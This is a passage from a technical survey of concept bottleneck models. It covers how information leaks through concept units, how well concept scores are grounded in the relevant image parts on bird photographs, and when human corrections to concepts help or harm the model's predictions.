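I(Z; X | C) = E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c) ) ] − E[ KL( p(z|c) ‖ q(z|c) ) ]

The subtracted part can't be negative, so

I(Z; X | C) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c) ) ]

The right-hand side can be calculated during training, and reducing it lowers the upper limit on the unwanted information. This limit can be higher than the actual amount. For example, if a unit gave the same distribution for every picture with black wings, but that distribution differed from the chosen one, the penalty would be positive even though no unwanted information leaked.

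For a yes-or-no concept, q is a bell curve centred on t = +3 if the concept is present and t = −3 if it is absent. The encoder computes a value f(x) and adds random noise to it. Both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the divergence between them is then

KL = (f(x) − t)² / 2

The penalty is therefore just a squared error. Each unit has a target that depends only on its concept, and training pulls it there. The total loss is

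L = L_Y + β Σ_j L_C,j + γ Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²

where β is the weight of the concept losses and γ the weight of the new penalty.

Suppose the fur unit has a value of 3.2 for cats and 2.8 for dogs. Each is 0.2 from the target of +3, so the penalty is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. Converting from natural logarithms to base 2 gives a limit of about 0.03 bits on what the unit can reveal about the species, compared with a full bit for the scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The noise is essential because a later layer could otherwise tell 3.2 from 2.8 every time. It rarely hides whether fur is present, because it pushes a value of +3 below zero only about once in 740 times.

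The targets also work for concepts that aren't simply present or absent. For wing colour, a unit made of several numbers can have a target of 3 for the right colour and 0 for the others. For a quantity such as age, the target is three times its value, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

### Results with the penalty

Almudévar and colleagues tried three strengths of the penalty. In each cell, the first number is the percentage by which the units reduce uncertainty about withheld properties related to the answer, so lower means less leakage. The second is the percentage of correct answers.

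| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
| Coloured rooms | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| Everyday photographs | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

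On the two artificial datasets, the strong penalty removed all the leakage the test could detect. Even the weak penalty removed all information about properties unrelated to the answer. The strong penalty lowered concept accuracy by only half a percentage point on birds and animals.

For coloured rooms under the weak penalty, measured leakage falls almost to zero, yet the model still answers perfectly, when the concepts alone allow about 30% accuracy. This is probably because the test measures leakage of the withheld properties, the colours of the floor and walls, while the answer is the object's shape. Units that carried the shape would give perfect answers but barely raise the leakage figure. A low leakage figure is therefore more convincing when accuracy has also fallen to what the concepts can support.

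The penalty barely helped on everyday photographs. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that success depends on the network's capacity, but the squared error may be part of the problem. If a concept is present with probability p, given everything in the picture, the unit value that minimizes the expected penalty is 3(2p − 1). In the earlier example, the dogs whose fur hid their collars would have "collar" units near 0, which would still reveal that they are dogs. A bigger network can't fix this if the collar isn't visible. Consistent with this explanation, models predicted every concept perfectly on the artificial datasets but were right only 85% of the time on everyday photographs.

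Choosing γ is also difficult because people seldom have labels for the information they want to remove. Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing it with the oracle impurity score, which needs only concept labels but may be too noisy to distinguish similar values of γ.

### Penalising all information about the input

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a similar idea but penalises I(Z; X), all the information that the concept units hold about the picture, including what they need for their concepts. The concept and task losses have to preserve the useful part. The method is therefore suited to removing information that helps with neither the concepts nor the answer, but it puts little pressure on the model to remove task leakage, such as the species information in the fur unit, because the task loss favours keeping that information.

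That may be why accuracy tended to rise with this method, whereas a strong minimality penalty lowered it. A jointly trained soft model's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a more varied set of photographs. On the bird data, its oracle impurity score, expressed as a percentage, fell from 4.7 to 2.0. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the concepts, impurity was higher and the method reduced it by a smaller share, from 16.3 to 13.3.

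It is unclear whether compression produced these gains. One of the paper's two versions estimates I(Z; X) directly. The other removes that quantity algebraically, which leaves a weaker concept loss and a term for the concepts' uncertainty, but the two versions perform about equally well. Tests of six penalty weights were inconclusive. The paper also reports that ordinary concept bottleneck models compressed the picture more than the penalised ones, and attributes this to the ordinary models discarding useful information as well.

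### The price of an incomplete concept set

If the units hold only their concepts, the model can be only as accurate as those concepts allow. With the strong minimality penalty, accuracy on the robot-arm pictures fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues say that this drop shouldn't count against the method, since it shows that the answers no longer rely on hidden information. They are right about what the drop shows, but someone who needs to identify the objects can't use the model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such losses make removing all leakage the wrong aim.

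Havasi and colleagues offer a way to estimate the price in advance:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Completeness is the information that the concepts give about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the picture give together. If the concepts supply 3 bits about a bird's species and adding the picture raises this to 6, completeness is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the picture adds nothing, but further concepts could still help a person who knows their true values. On the bird data, completeness reached 1 while extra concept labels were still improving accuracy, probably because some of them, such as belly colour, described parts of the bird that the picture didn't show.

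To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no values, 100 for birds and 20 for patients. As they removed named concepts, this model stayed about as accurate as a jointly trained soft model. They can also switch the side channel off by having a small network predict its values from the named concepts alone and averaging over those predictions. This returns accuracy to that of a model without a side channel. The model can therefore give one answer that its named concepts fully explain and a more accurate one that also uses the side channel, and a person can see where the two differ.

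Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies what the concepts lack without getting mixed up with them. Divide each concept's representation into a part C̄_i, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder R_i, and let R be all the remainders together. The two conditions are:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, all other representations) ≈ I(Y; C_i | all other concepts)

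Sufficiency means that the remainders hold all the information about the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that the correctable part still adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would. If the remainder already held a copy of "black wings", the correctable part would add nothing, and localisation would fail.

These conditions are compatible with minimal named units, as long as the model can hold the extra information elsewhere. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, keeping the penalty on the named units and adding an unlabelled unit for whatever else the answer needs. Their penalty wouldn't stop the new unit from copying the named concepts, so the model would also need a loss that discourages copying, such as the one Espinosa Zarlenga applies to answers computed from the true concept labels.

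## Do concept scores respond to the evidence their names imply?

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to judge the concept. For a "curved beak" unit, that evidence is the beak. A unit can pass every test for leakage without being grounded. If the model recognises the species and then assigns the concept labels that go with it, the "curved beak" unit can match its label every time and carry no other information, yet covering the beak wouldn't change the score.

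Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined how closely concept scores on the standard bird dataset depend on the evidence their names imply. They conclude that neither concept accuracy nor species accuracy can determine this, partly because of the dataset's labels.

### What the bird labels reward

All photographs of a species share the same training labels, which come from a majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with what crowd workers had recorded for each photograph and found that they matched on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations workers were certain about discards 45% of the pairs but raises agreement only to about 84%, so the workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch.

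Some disagreements arise because the photograph doesn't show a part whose colour the species label lists. Others arise because voting erases differences within a species, such as between males and females. Workers also make mistakes, such as recording tail features when only the head is visible. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker recorded a concept that the species label marks as absent.

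A model that matched the annotators on every photograph would score about 82% on the species labels, but the concept models in the audit scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that such models predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible. This probably explains much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it. Where an annotator made a mistake and the species label is right, a model could also beat 82% by identifying what is in the photograph more accurately.

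They then asked how well the per-photograph concepts identify a species on their own. They trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' 112 yes-or-no answers, without the photographs. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models report more than 70%. (The species labels would make this test meaningless, because each species has its own list.)

A model can legitimately exceed 37.5%, because the workers' mistakes lower that figure and a model given the photograph may score some concepts more accurately than they did. Yes-or-no answers also discard differences of degree, such as how strongly a beak curves. A gap of more than 30 percentage points still needs an explanation.

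### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Concept embedding models give each concept a vector as well as a displayed score, and some of their extra accuracy comes from the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues trained one linear classifier to predict the species from the displayed scores alone and another to predict it from the vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and training labels | Model's own answer | From displayed scores | From vectors |
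|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, species labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| Concept embedding, per-photograph labels | 67.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, species labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | – |
| Ordinary bottleneck, per-photograph labels | 58.2 | 57.2 | – |

The concept embedding model's answers can't be fully rebuilt from the scores that a person sees. The shortfall is 7 percentage points with species labels and 15 with per-photograph labels, and the vectors supply most or all of what is missing. The ordinary bottleneck model also has a small shortfall, but its task predictor receives only concept scores, so the shortfall probably reflects differences in how the two classifiers learned rather than information bypassing the scores.

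Even so, the displayed scores alone identify about 70% of the birds when the models learn from species labels. To find out how species information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a model whose parts they could change separately. It scores each concept at every position in the picture and keeps the highest score. They trained it on concept labels only, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from its scores. They then limited how much of the picture each feature could use.

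| What each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

A patch of 33 × 33 pixels covers about 2% of each 224-pixel-wide picture. When features are limited to such patches, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores falls from 72% to 43%, which suggests that much of the species information comes from the wider picture. But patch size may not account for the whole drop, because the patch-based networks, called BagNets, also have a different architecture and may be weaker in other ways. Very small patches also miss legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing.

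Adding a species loss to training restores some of the species information. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with the 33-pixel model, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

They point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, so the restricted scores carry roughly as much information about the species as the annotated concepts do. I don't find this match very informative, because the 43% model learned from species labels while the reference uses per-photograph labels. When the same design learned from per-photograph labels, its scores reached only 25%. Two sets of scores can also be equally informative about the species while drawing on different parts of the bird.

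### The head stands in for the body

With small patches, you can trace each score to the exact place in the image that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether that place was within about 34 pixels of the body part the concept describes. They included a concept only if it was present, it was correctly predicted, and the part was visible.

| Part the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-photograph labels |
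|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When labels were assigned by species, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is often the best clue to a bird's species, and the species determines every label. Per-photograph labels weaken this shortcut because two birds with similar heads can have different labels. The model still locates tails and legs poorly, probably in part because they are small and lie at the edge of the bird.

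A stricter test measured how often a score's patch was closer to the right part than to another part with the same kind of attribute. For example, the patch for "white belly" had to be closer to the belly than to the back. The model trained on species labels was right 52% of the time and the one trained on per-photograph labels 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Even with the better labels, the scores often failed to distinguish between parts.

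### Saliency maps

In most networks, researchers can't directly see which part of an image produced a concept score, so they estimate it with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg, even when they trained the concept encoder independently of the species task. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that a model could predict a beak's length without relying on the beak, and that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps.

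Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned such examples into a benchmark. They drew a box of fixed size around the strongest point on each concept's map and checked whether it contained the annotated part. For standard concept bottleneck models built on eight networks, the box contained the part in only 12% to 26% of cases.

These maps are indirect evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models. A more convincing test is to remove the part of the image that a concept describes and check whether the concept's score changes. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%. After they removed the bird's entire head, the probability was still 82.7%.

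### Hiding the evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues blacked out either the region a concept describes or the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how far the concept's score moved. A grounded score should move a lot in the first case and little in the second. In bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model's scores moved by an average of 0.113 when the relevant part was hidden and 0.107 when an irrelevant part was. The difference was larger in everyday photographs, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 against 0.095).

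For a concept embedding model, the bird figures were only 0.035 and 0.034. Raman and colleagues recommend these models where possible, partly because changes outside a concept's region affect their scores less. But that stability doesn't make a score well grounded if the score also hardly changes when the concept's own evidence disappears.

The audit's occlusion test supports the same conclusion. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that each concept describes, an unrelated part, or a random area. The table gives the average fall in the concept's score, calculated from their reported differences. The 33-pixel model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the other model's from 0 to 1, so the falls are comparable only within each column.

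| Blurred area | 33-pixel model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's own part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

Blurring a concept's own part changed the concept embedding model's answer in 19.4% of cases, but the displayed scores hardly moved, so someone reading the scores would have little idea why the answer had changed. Probabilities close to 1 exaggerate this stability. For example, if the raw score behind a probability falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. But that doesn't explain why blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect.

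The 33-pixel model responds much more strongly to local evidence, but often to evidence from the wrong part. Blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

### When correlated evidence is good enough

It can be reasonable for a model to use a bird's head to predict the colour of its tail. If a branch hides the tail, an experienced birdwatcher can still infer its colour from the species. The concept loss rewards the same inference, since it is lowest when the score equals P(c | x), the probability of the concept label c given the whole picture x.

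Raman and colleagues prove a result that shows how well such indirect prediction can work. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and uses s of them as cues for another concept. Each cue applies to at least a share β of the pictures and, when it applies, is wrong at most a share α of the time. Then some predictor that uses only these cues has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

If the cues are independent, the second term is the chance that no cue applies. With five cues that each apply to half the pictures and are wrong 5% of the time, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so a model could predict tail colour with 92% accuracy without using the tail itself.

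A colour score based on the bird's species is fine if you only want the most likely colour and the birds resemble those in the training data. But if 99% of a species have blue crowns, the score is right 99% of the time and wrong about every exception, and exceptions are often the reason for looking at the concept. A doctor, for example, may want to know that a patient *lacks* a sign that usually accompanies the disease.

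*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests concept scores on 38,400 generated pictures of birds with one feature changed. An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so the researchers generated two pictures together, one of the jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown, and forced them to share much of their early structure. An automatic check and human reviewers then filtered the results. When shown a blue jay with a yellow crown, a concept bottleneck model predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. Models trained on per-photograph labels and leading vision-language models also failed to detect the changed features reliably.

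Concept scores based on correlated evidence also fail as a check on the model's answer. If a model gives "curved beak" a high score because it has already recognised the species, that score adds no independent support for the species, though it appears to. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a general problem of deep networks, not one specific to concept models. The cause is general, but concept models are more likely to mislead people because each score is named after the evidence it is supposed to reflect.

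### Tying concepts to parts of the picture

A standard concept bottleneck model averages its features over the whole picture before predicting concepts, which mixes features of the beak with those of everything else. Huang and colleagues replaced this step with 2,000 prototypes, learned vectors that each stand for a recurring visual detail. The model finds where each prototype best matches the picture and predicts the concepts from how strong those matches are. Additional losses keep positions in the late layers aligned with positions in the picture and encourage the model to predict concepts about the same body part from the same place.

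On their benchmark, the share of correctly located concepts rose to between 42% and 71%, and species accuracy was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than for the standard models. The new model's maps come from its own prototypes and the older models' from a saliency method, so part of the improvement in location may be due to the different way of making maps. But concept accuracy dropped significantly when the researchers deleted the relevant regions, which is better evidence that the model was using them.

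*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns without human concept labels. The researchers use CLIP, a vision-language model, to suggest which concepts each image patch might show, and give each concept a prototype. Training then encourages each concept's score to depend on the patches that resemble its prototype. When they deleted the relevant part of a bird, scores kept 79% of their value, compared with 87% and 90% for two earlier models. On photographs of skin disease, scores kept 66%, compared with 81% and 89%. The scores thus depended more on the relevant evidence than those of the earlier models, but most of their value remained when it was removed. Jeon and colleagues also note that CLIP isn't designed to identify fine details, which limits how well it can guide the prototypes.

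*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach. It uses a segmentation network to extract each part of a picture and mask everything else, so the masked pixels can't influence that part's concepts. The model then matches each part to a prototype, which people can view as an image, and gives the part that prototype's concepts. If a prototype shows a 1 but is labelled "5", a person can correct the label. In a test on coloured digits with deliberately noisy labels, correcting such prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

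The method loses some accuracy on harder pictures. On faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. It matched the ordinary model on the bird dataset, but Colamonaco and colleagues treated each bird picture as a single part. Each prototype was therefore a whole bird with a complete list of concepts, so matching a picture to a prototype is close to looking up the species.

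None of these designs makes the model use the right evidence when the wrong evidence predicts the labels just as well. The 33-pixel model was limited to small patches, but training on species labels still led it to use the head. More varied training data can help. Raman and colleagues found that as they trained on more combinations of concepts, a concept's score varied less among pictures with the same label for that concept. Pictures like Bader and colleagues' yellow-crowned jays could supply the missing combinations, although their published set is intended for testing models.

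## Does correcting a concept improve the answer?

When a concept score is wrong, a person can replace it with the right value and have the model compute its answer again. Researchers call this an intervention. It changes only a number inside the model, so it can help even if the concept doesn't cause the answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but if the two usually occur together, correcting the swelling score can still improve the model's estimate of arthritis.

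The bird model mistook a crow for a raven because it scored the bird 0.40 for medium size and 0.55 for large. Suppose a birdwatcher corrects these scores to 1 and 0. With the same weights, the crow's total rises from 4.90 to 6.70 and the raven's falls from 5.35 to 3.70, so the model's probability for "crow" rises from 39% to 95%.

### The gains in 2020

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true values from their datasets. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related concepts as a group, such as all the wing colours, but only if the photograph showed that part. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, probably because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird in question. They call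 the bird results optimistic, since real people make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look the same.

Independently trained models gained the most from corrections. Their task predictors had learned from true concept labels, which are what a correction supplies. One jointly trained X-ray model with a weak concept loss did slightly worse when true values replaced its own concept scores.

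### The 5th and 95th percentiles

On the X-rays, a correction simply copies the radiologist's grade into the unit. The sequential and joint bird models are harder to correct because their task predictors receive raw scores instead of probabilities. A raw score z corresponds to the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which reaches 1 only if z is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore looked at the values each unit takes over the training photographs. To mark a concept as present, they set its unit to the 95th percentile of those values, and to mark it as absent, to the 5th. They called the rule ad hoc and suspected that it was one reason these models gained less from corrections. Other researchers adopted it anyway.

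Under this rule, the strength of "present" depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a unit gives every photograph with the concept a higher value than every photograph without it. If half the photographs have the concept, the 95th percentile is higher than the values of nine in ten of them. If only 5% have it, as with the rarest concepts in the bird data, the 95th percentile is about the lowest value among them. If 2% have it, the 95th percentile falls among the photographs without the concept, so a person who marks it as present gives the unit a value that normally means "absent".

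Almudévar and colleagues have a more basic objection. To correct a unit properly, you need p(z | c), the distribution of the values it takes when its concept has the label c. An ordinary concept bottleneck model leaves this undefined, because the unit may also hold other information, and then the label alone doesn't determine its value. By Bayes' rule, the distribution should be

p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / p(c)

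where p(z) is how often the unit takes each value, whatever the label. Working backwards from a probability to a raw score ignores p(z). Many units have two clusters of values, one for each label. A sound correction would draw from the right cluster, but the percentile rule gives every picture the same value, often at the cluster's outer edge.

They also object to splitting a property such as wing colour into separate yes-or-no concepts. In a test on artificial data with four classes, the separate scores were often close to 1 for several classes at once.

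In the minimal models of Almudévar and colleagues, the training penalty pulls each unit towards a target such as +3 or −3, so a correction can set the unit to the same target. On everyday photographs and birds, these models gained the most from corrections when the penalty was weak or medium, while an ordinary bottleneck's error could rise as more concepts were corrected. On animals, where every model leaked little, the designs hardly differed. The researchers attribute the rising error to leakage. This is plausible, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that accuracy rises steadily with each corrected group of concepts in models trained with a penalty on extra information. But the minimal models differ from ordinary ones both in how much they leak and in how they are corrected, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

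### How a right value can spoil a right answer

A correction replaces only part of what many task predictors receive. Suppose a model's answer is the sum of one concept score and a side channel, an unlabelled path from the picture:

ŷ = ĉ + s

For one picture, the concept's true value and the right answer are both 1. The encoder misses the concept, and the side channel makes up for it.

| | Concept | Side channel | Answer |
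|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 (right) |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 2 (wrong) |

Training can easily produce such a model. The side channel receives the same picture as the encoder, and the task loss depends only on the sum, so it is enough for s to equal y − ĉ. After a correction, the answer is then off by

(c + s) − y = c − ĉ

The corrected answer is therefore wrong whenever the concept score was wrong, which is the only time anyone would want to correct it.

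The harm arises because correcting a concept doesn't change the side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this behaviour in its own design, where a correction updates only the path from the concept to the answer.

In a model without a side channel, correcting a concept can make the answer worse by erasing information. If a fur score of 0.7 means "dog" and 0.9 means "cat", setting both to 1 removes the difference the model used to tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar effect in joint models trained on only nine of 85 animal concepts. The models' accuracy dropped as corrections replaced the scores.

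Correcting concepts can raise overall accuracy while turning some right answers wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Raising the score of every concept labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. This fixed 41% of the wrong answers but made 2.7% of the right ones wrong. In every hundred photographs, about 7.5 went from wrong to right and 2.2 from right to wrong. When the researchers shuffled which label belonged to which concept, accuracy was only 81.1%, so the gain depended on what the concepts meant.

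The source of the concepts also matters. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzynski, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested models on artificial robots whose true concepts they knew. Correcting the true concepts made most models more accurate, but correcting automatically produced concepts made some less accurate. Sometimes a correction had almost no effect. One design replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and these two vectors were nearly identical when the design's detector couldn't recognise the concept.

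According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), models that bypassed their concepts less gained more from accurate corrections but also lost more from mistaken ones.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections useless, but argues that it doesn't always. Without leakage, correcting concepts only helps up to a point when the concept set is incomplete. On the bird task with 22 of the 112 concepts, a strict model with all 22 corrected was still less accurate than a well-trained hybrid model with several corrected.

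On this view, corrections can still work if the leakage is benign, meaning sufficient and localised. Ordinary joint training isn't enough. A hybrid model trained this way with 500 unlabelled units gained almost nothing from corrections on the 22-concept task. With all 112 concepts, such models improved, but less than a strict model.

Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is the extra loss on answers computed from the true concept labels, in other words the loss after full correction. If the task predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this loss can reach is the uncertainty about the answer Y that is left once you know the true concepts C and the remainder R, which corrections leave alone:

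H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can lower this limit only by increasing I(Y; R | C), the information about Y that the remainder R adds to the concepts C. Sufficiency requires this information to be as large as possible.

With this extra loss, corrections began to help the large hybrid model and several others that had barely responded to them. The extra loss even worked on an ordinary network with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 of its neurons and replaced their values with concept labels when computing the extra loss. The trained network responded to corrections, and the neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This fits the hypothesis that networks tend to store concepts in the simplest way.

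Espinosa Zarlenga also warns that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful corrections, because they depend on the task predictor as well.

### A small loss of information, a large error

In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga was among the authors of a proof of how badly corrections can go even when leakage looks benign. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

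harm(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average task loss after correcting those concepts and R(∅) is the loss before any correction. They speak of full harm if S contains every listed concept and partial harm if it contains only some. A negative value means that the corrections helped.

The proof uses an invented task with one listed concept C and one unlisted factor U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is Y = C + bU, where b is a large number. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. The side channel stores 0 if U matches the *predicted* concept and 1 if it doesn't. The task predictor then computes U by comparing the side channel with the concept score.

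If b is 10 and a picture has C = 1 and U = 0, the right answer is 1. The encoder wrongly predicts 0 for the concept. This prediction matches U, so the side channel stores 0 to indicate a match. The task predictor then computes that U is 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. When a person corrects the concept to 1, the side channel still indicates a match, so the task predictor computes that U is 1 and outputs 11, which is off by 10.

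If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the representation nearly meets both conditions for benign leakage. Localisation holds exactly, and the side channel falls only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. Making p smaller and b larger can bring this shortfall arbitrarily close to zero while making the harm arbitrarily large.

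The proof depends on that small shortfall. If sufficiency held exactly, the true concept and the side channel together would contain all the picture's information about the answer. A task predictor fitted to corrected inputs could then do at least as well as any predictor that uses the picture alone, so full correction needn't make the answer worse. But trained networks are unlikely to reach exact sufficiency, and a tiny gap in bits can mean a huge error if rare mistakes are heavily penalized. Even exact sufficiency wouldn't guarantee this for partial corrections, where the task predictor receives some true values and some of the encoder's own scores.

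### Penalising every step for the worse

A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person will usually check only a few of them. The loss after correcting every concept doesn't show whether correcting a few helps. Suppose a model has two concepts, and its average task loss is 1.0 with no corrections, 1.2 after one and 0.8 after both. Full correction helps, but a person who stops after the first correction gets worse answers on average than with no correction.

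Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty on each step that raises the loss:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)) ]

Here ℓ is the task loss for one example, S is the set of concepts already corrected and i is the next one. If the example's loss changes in the same way, the penalty is 0.2 for the first step and zero for the second. Fifty concepts have 2⁵⁰ possible sets, too many to check, so each training batch uses a few randomly sampled steps. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the task predictor but not the concept scores, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

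The first test of both losses used artificial data with five listed concepts, so all 120 orders of correction could be checked. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The loss applied after full correction removed the harm at the end but left some at intermediate steps. Adding the step penalty reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The step penalty alone was less effective against harm after full correction.

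The experiment on bird photographs used 80 different sets of 50 concepts, with hybrid models trained on each set. The models had 32 unlabelled units, and their concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. After ordinary training, correcting all the concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. When the training objective included the loss after full correction, correcting all the concepts lowered the average loss by 0.0019. The table shows the effect of adding the step penalty.

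| | Loss after full correction | With the step penalty as well |
|---|---|---|
| Largest partial harm, on average | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy before corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared concept error | 0.156 | 0.146 |

Ordinary training gave a species accuracy of 77.9% and a concept error of 0.141, so both new versions predicted the concepts slightly less well.

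The problem looks worse when measured by the share of harmful orders than by the size of the harm. Verghese and colleagues count any rise in loss above 0.00000001 as harmful. A rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the right species by about 0.5% of its value, for example from 80% to 79.6%. But each figure is an average over all the test birds, so it could hide a few large failures like the spoiled ImageNet answers. Some of the harm may also come from crowd workers' mistakes in labelling individual photographs, since their labels served as the true values.

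In both experiments, corrections did harm more often when the listed concepts explained less of the answer. Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction can create a combination of concept scores and side-channel values that the task predictor never met in training. This can happen even with a complete concept set. For example, correcting only the crow's "medium size" score to 1 leaves its "large size" score at 0.55. They also note that they corrected concepts in random order, which people are unlikely to do.

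### Updating the side channel

All these results assume that the side channel keeps its old value. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop that assumption. For each picture, their network estimates a joint bell-curve distribution over the concept scores and the side-channel units, including how they vary together. When a person corrects a concept, the model updates everything that depends on it. With one concept and one side-channel unit, the new average value of the unit is

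s_new = s + [cov(c, s) / var(c)] × (c_corrected − ĉ)

where cov is the covariance of the two and var the variance of the concept score. In the harm example, suppose the covariance is the variance with a minus sign. Correcting the concept from 0 to 1 then lowers the side channel from 1 to 0, and the answer is still 1.

This works only if the side channel depends partly on the concepts. A correction doesn't change a side channel that is independent of the concepts, and one that depends on them too strongly mostly repeats the information they already provide. Marcou and colleagues also train with the loss computed after all concepts are corrected, and still set corrected scores using the 5th and 95th percentiles. They report that on incomplete concept sets, their models were more accurate than competing designs and still improved with corrections.

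### Inputs unlike the training data

Corrections could be especially useful for unusual inputs, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding random specks to photographs. In a strict bottleneck model, a correction sets a unit to the same value whatever the picture, so once they had corrected every concept, the model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones.

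Concept embedding models were much less accurate on noisy photographs even after full correction. The network computes both of a concept's vectors from the noisy picture, so the noise reaches the task predictor whichever vector a correction selects. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, in which the extra information that makes up for missing concepts on familiar pictures becomes misleading on unfamiliar ones.

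They propose a minimum standard for any input: after a correction, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that knows only the corrected concepts. Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet it by splitting each vector into a shared part and a part computed from the picture:

c⁺ = shared⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × picture-specific⁺

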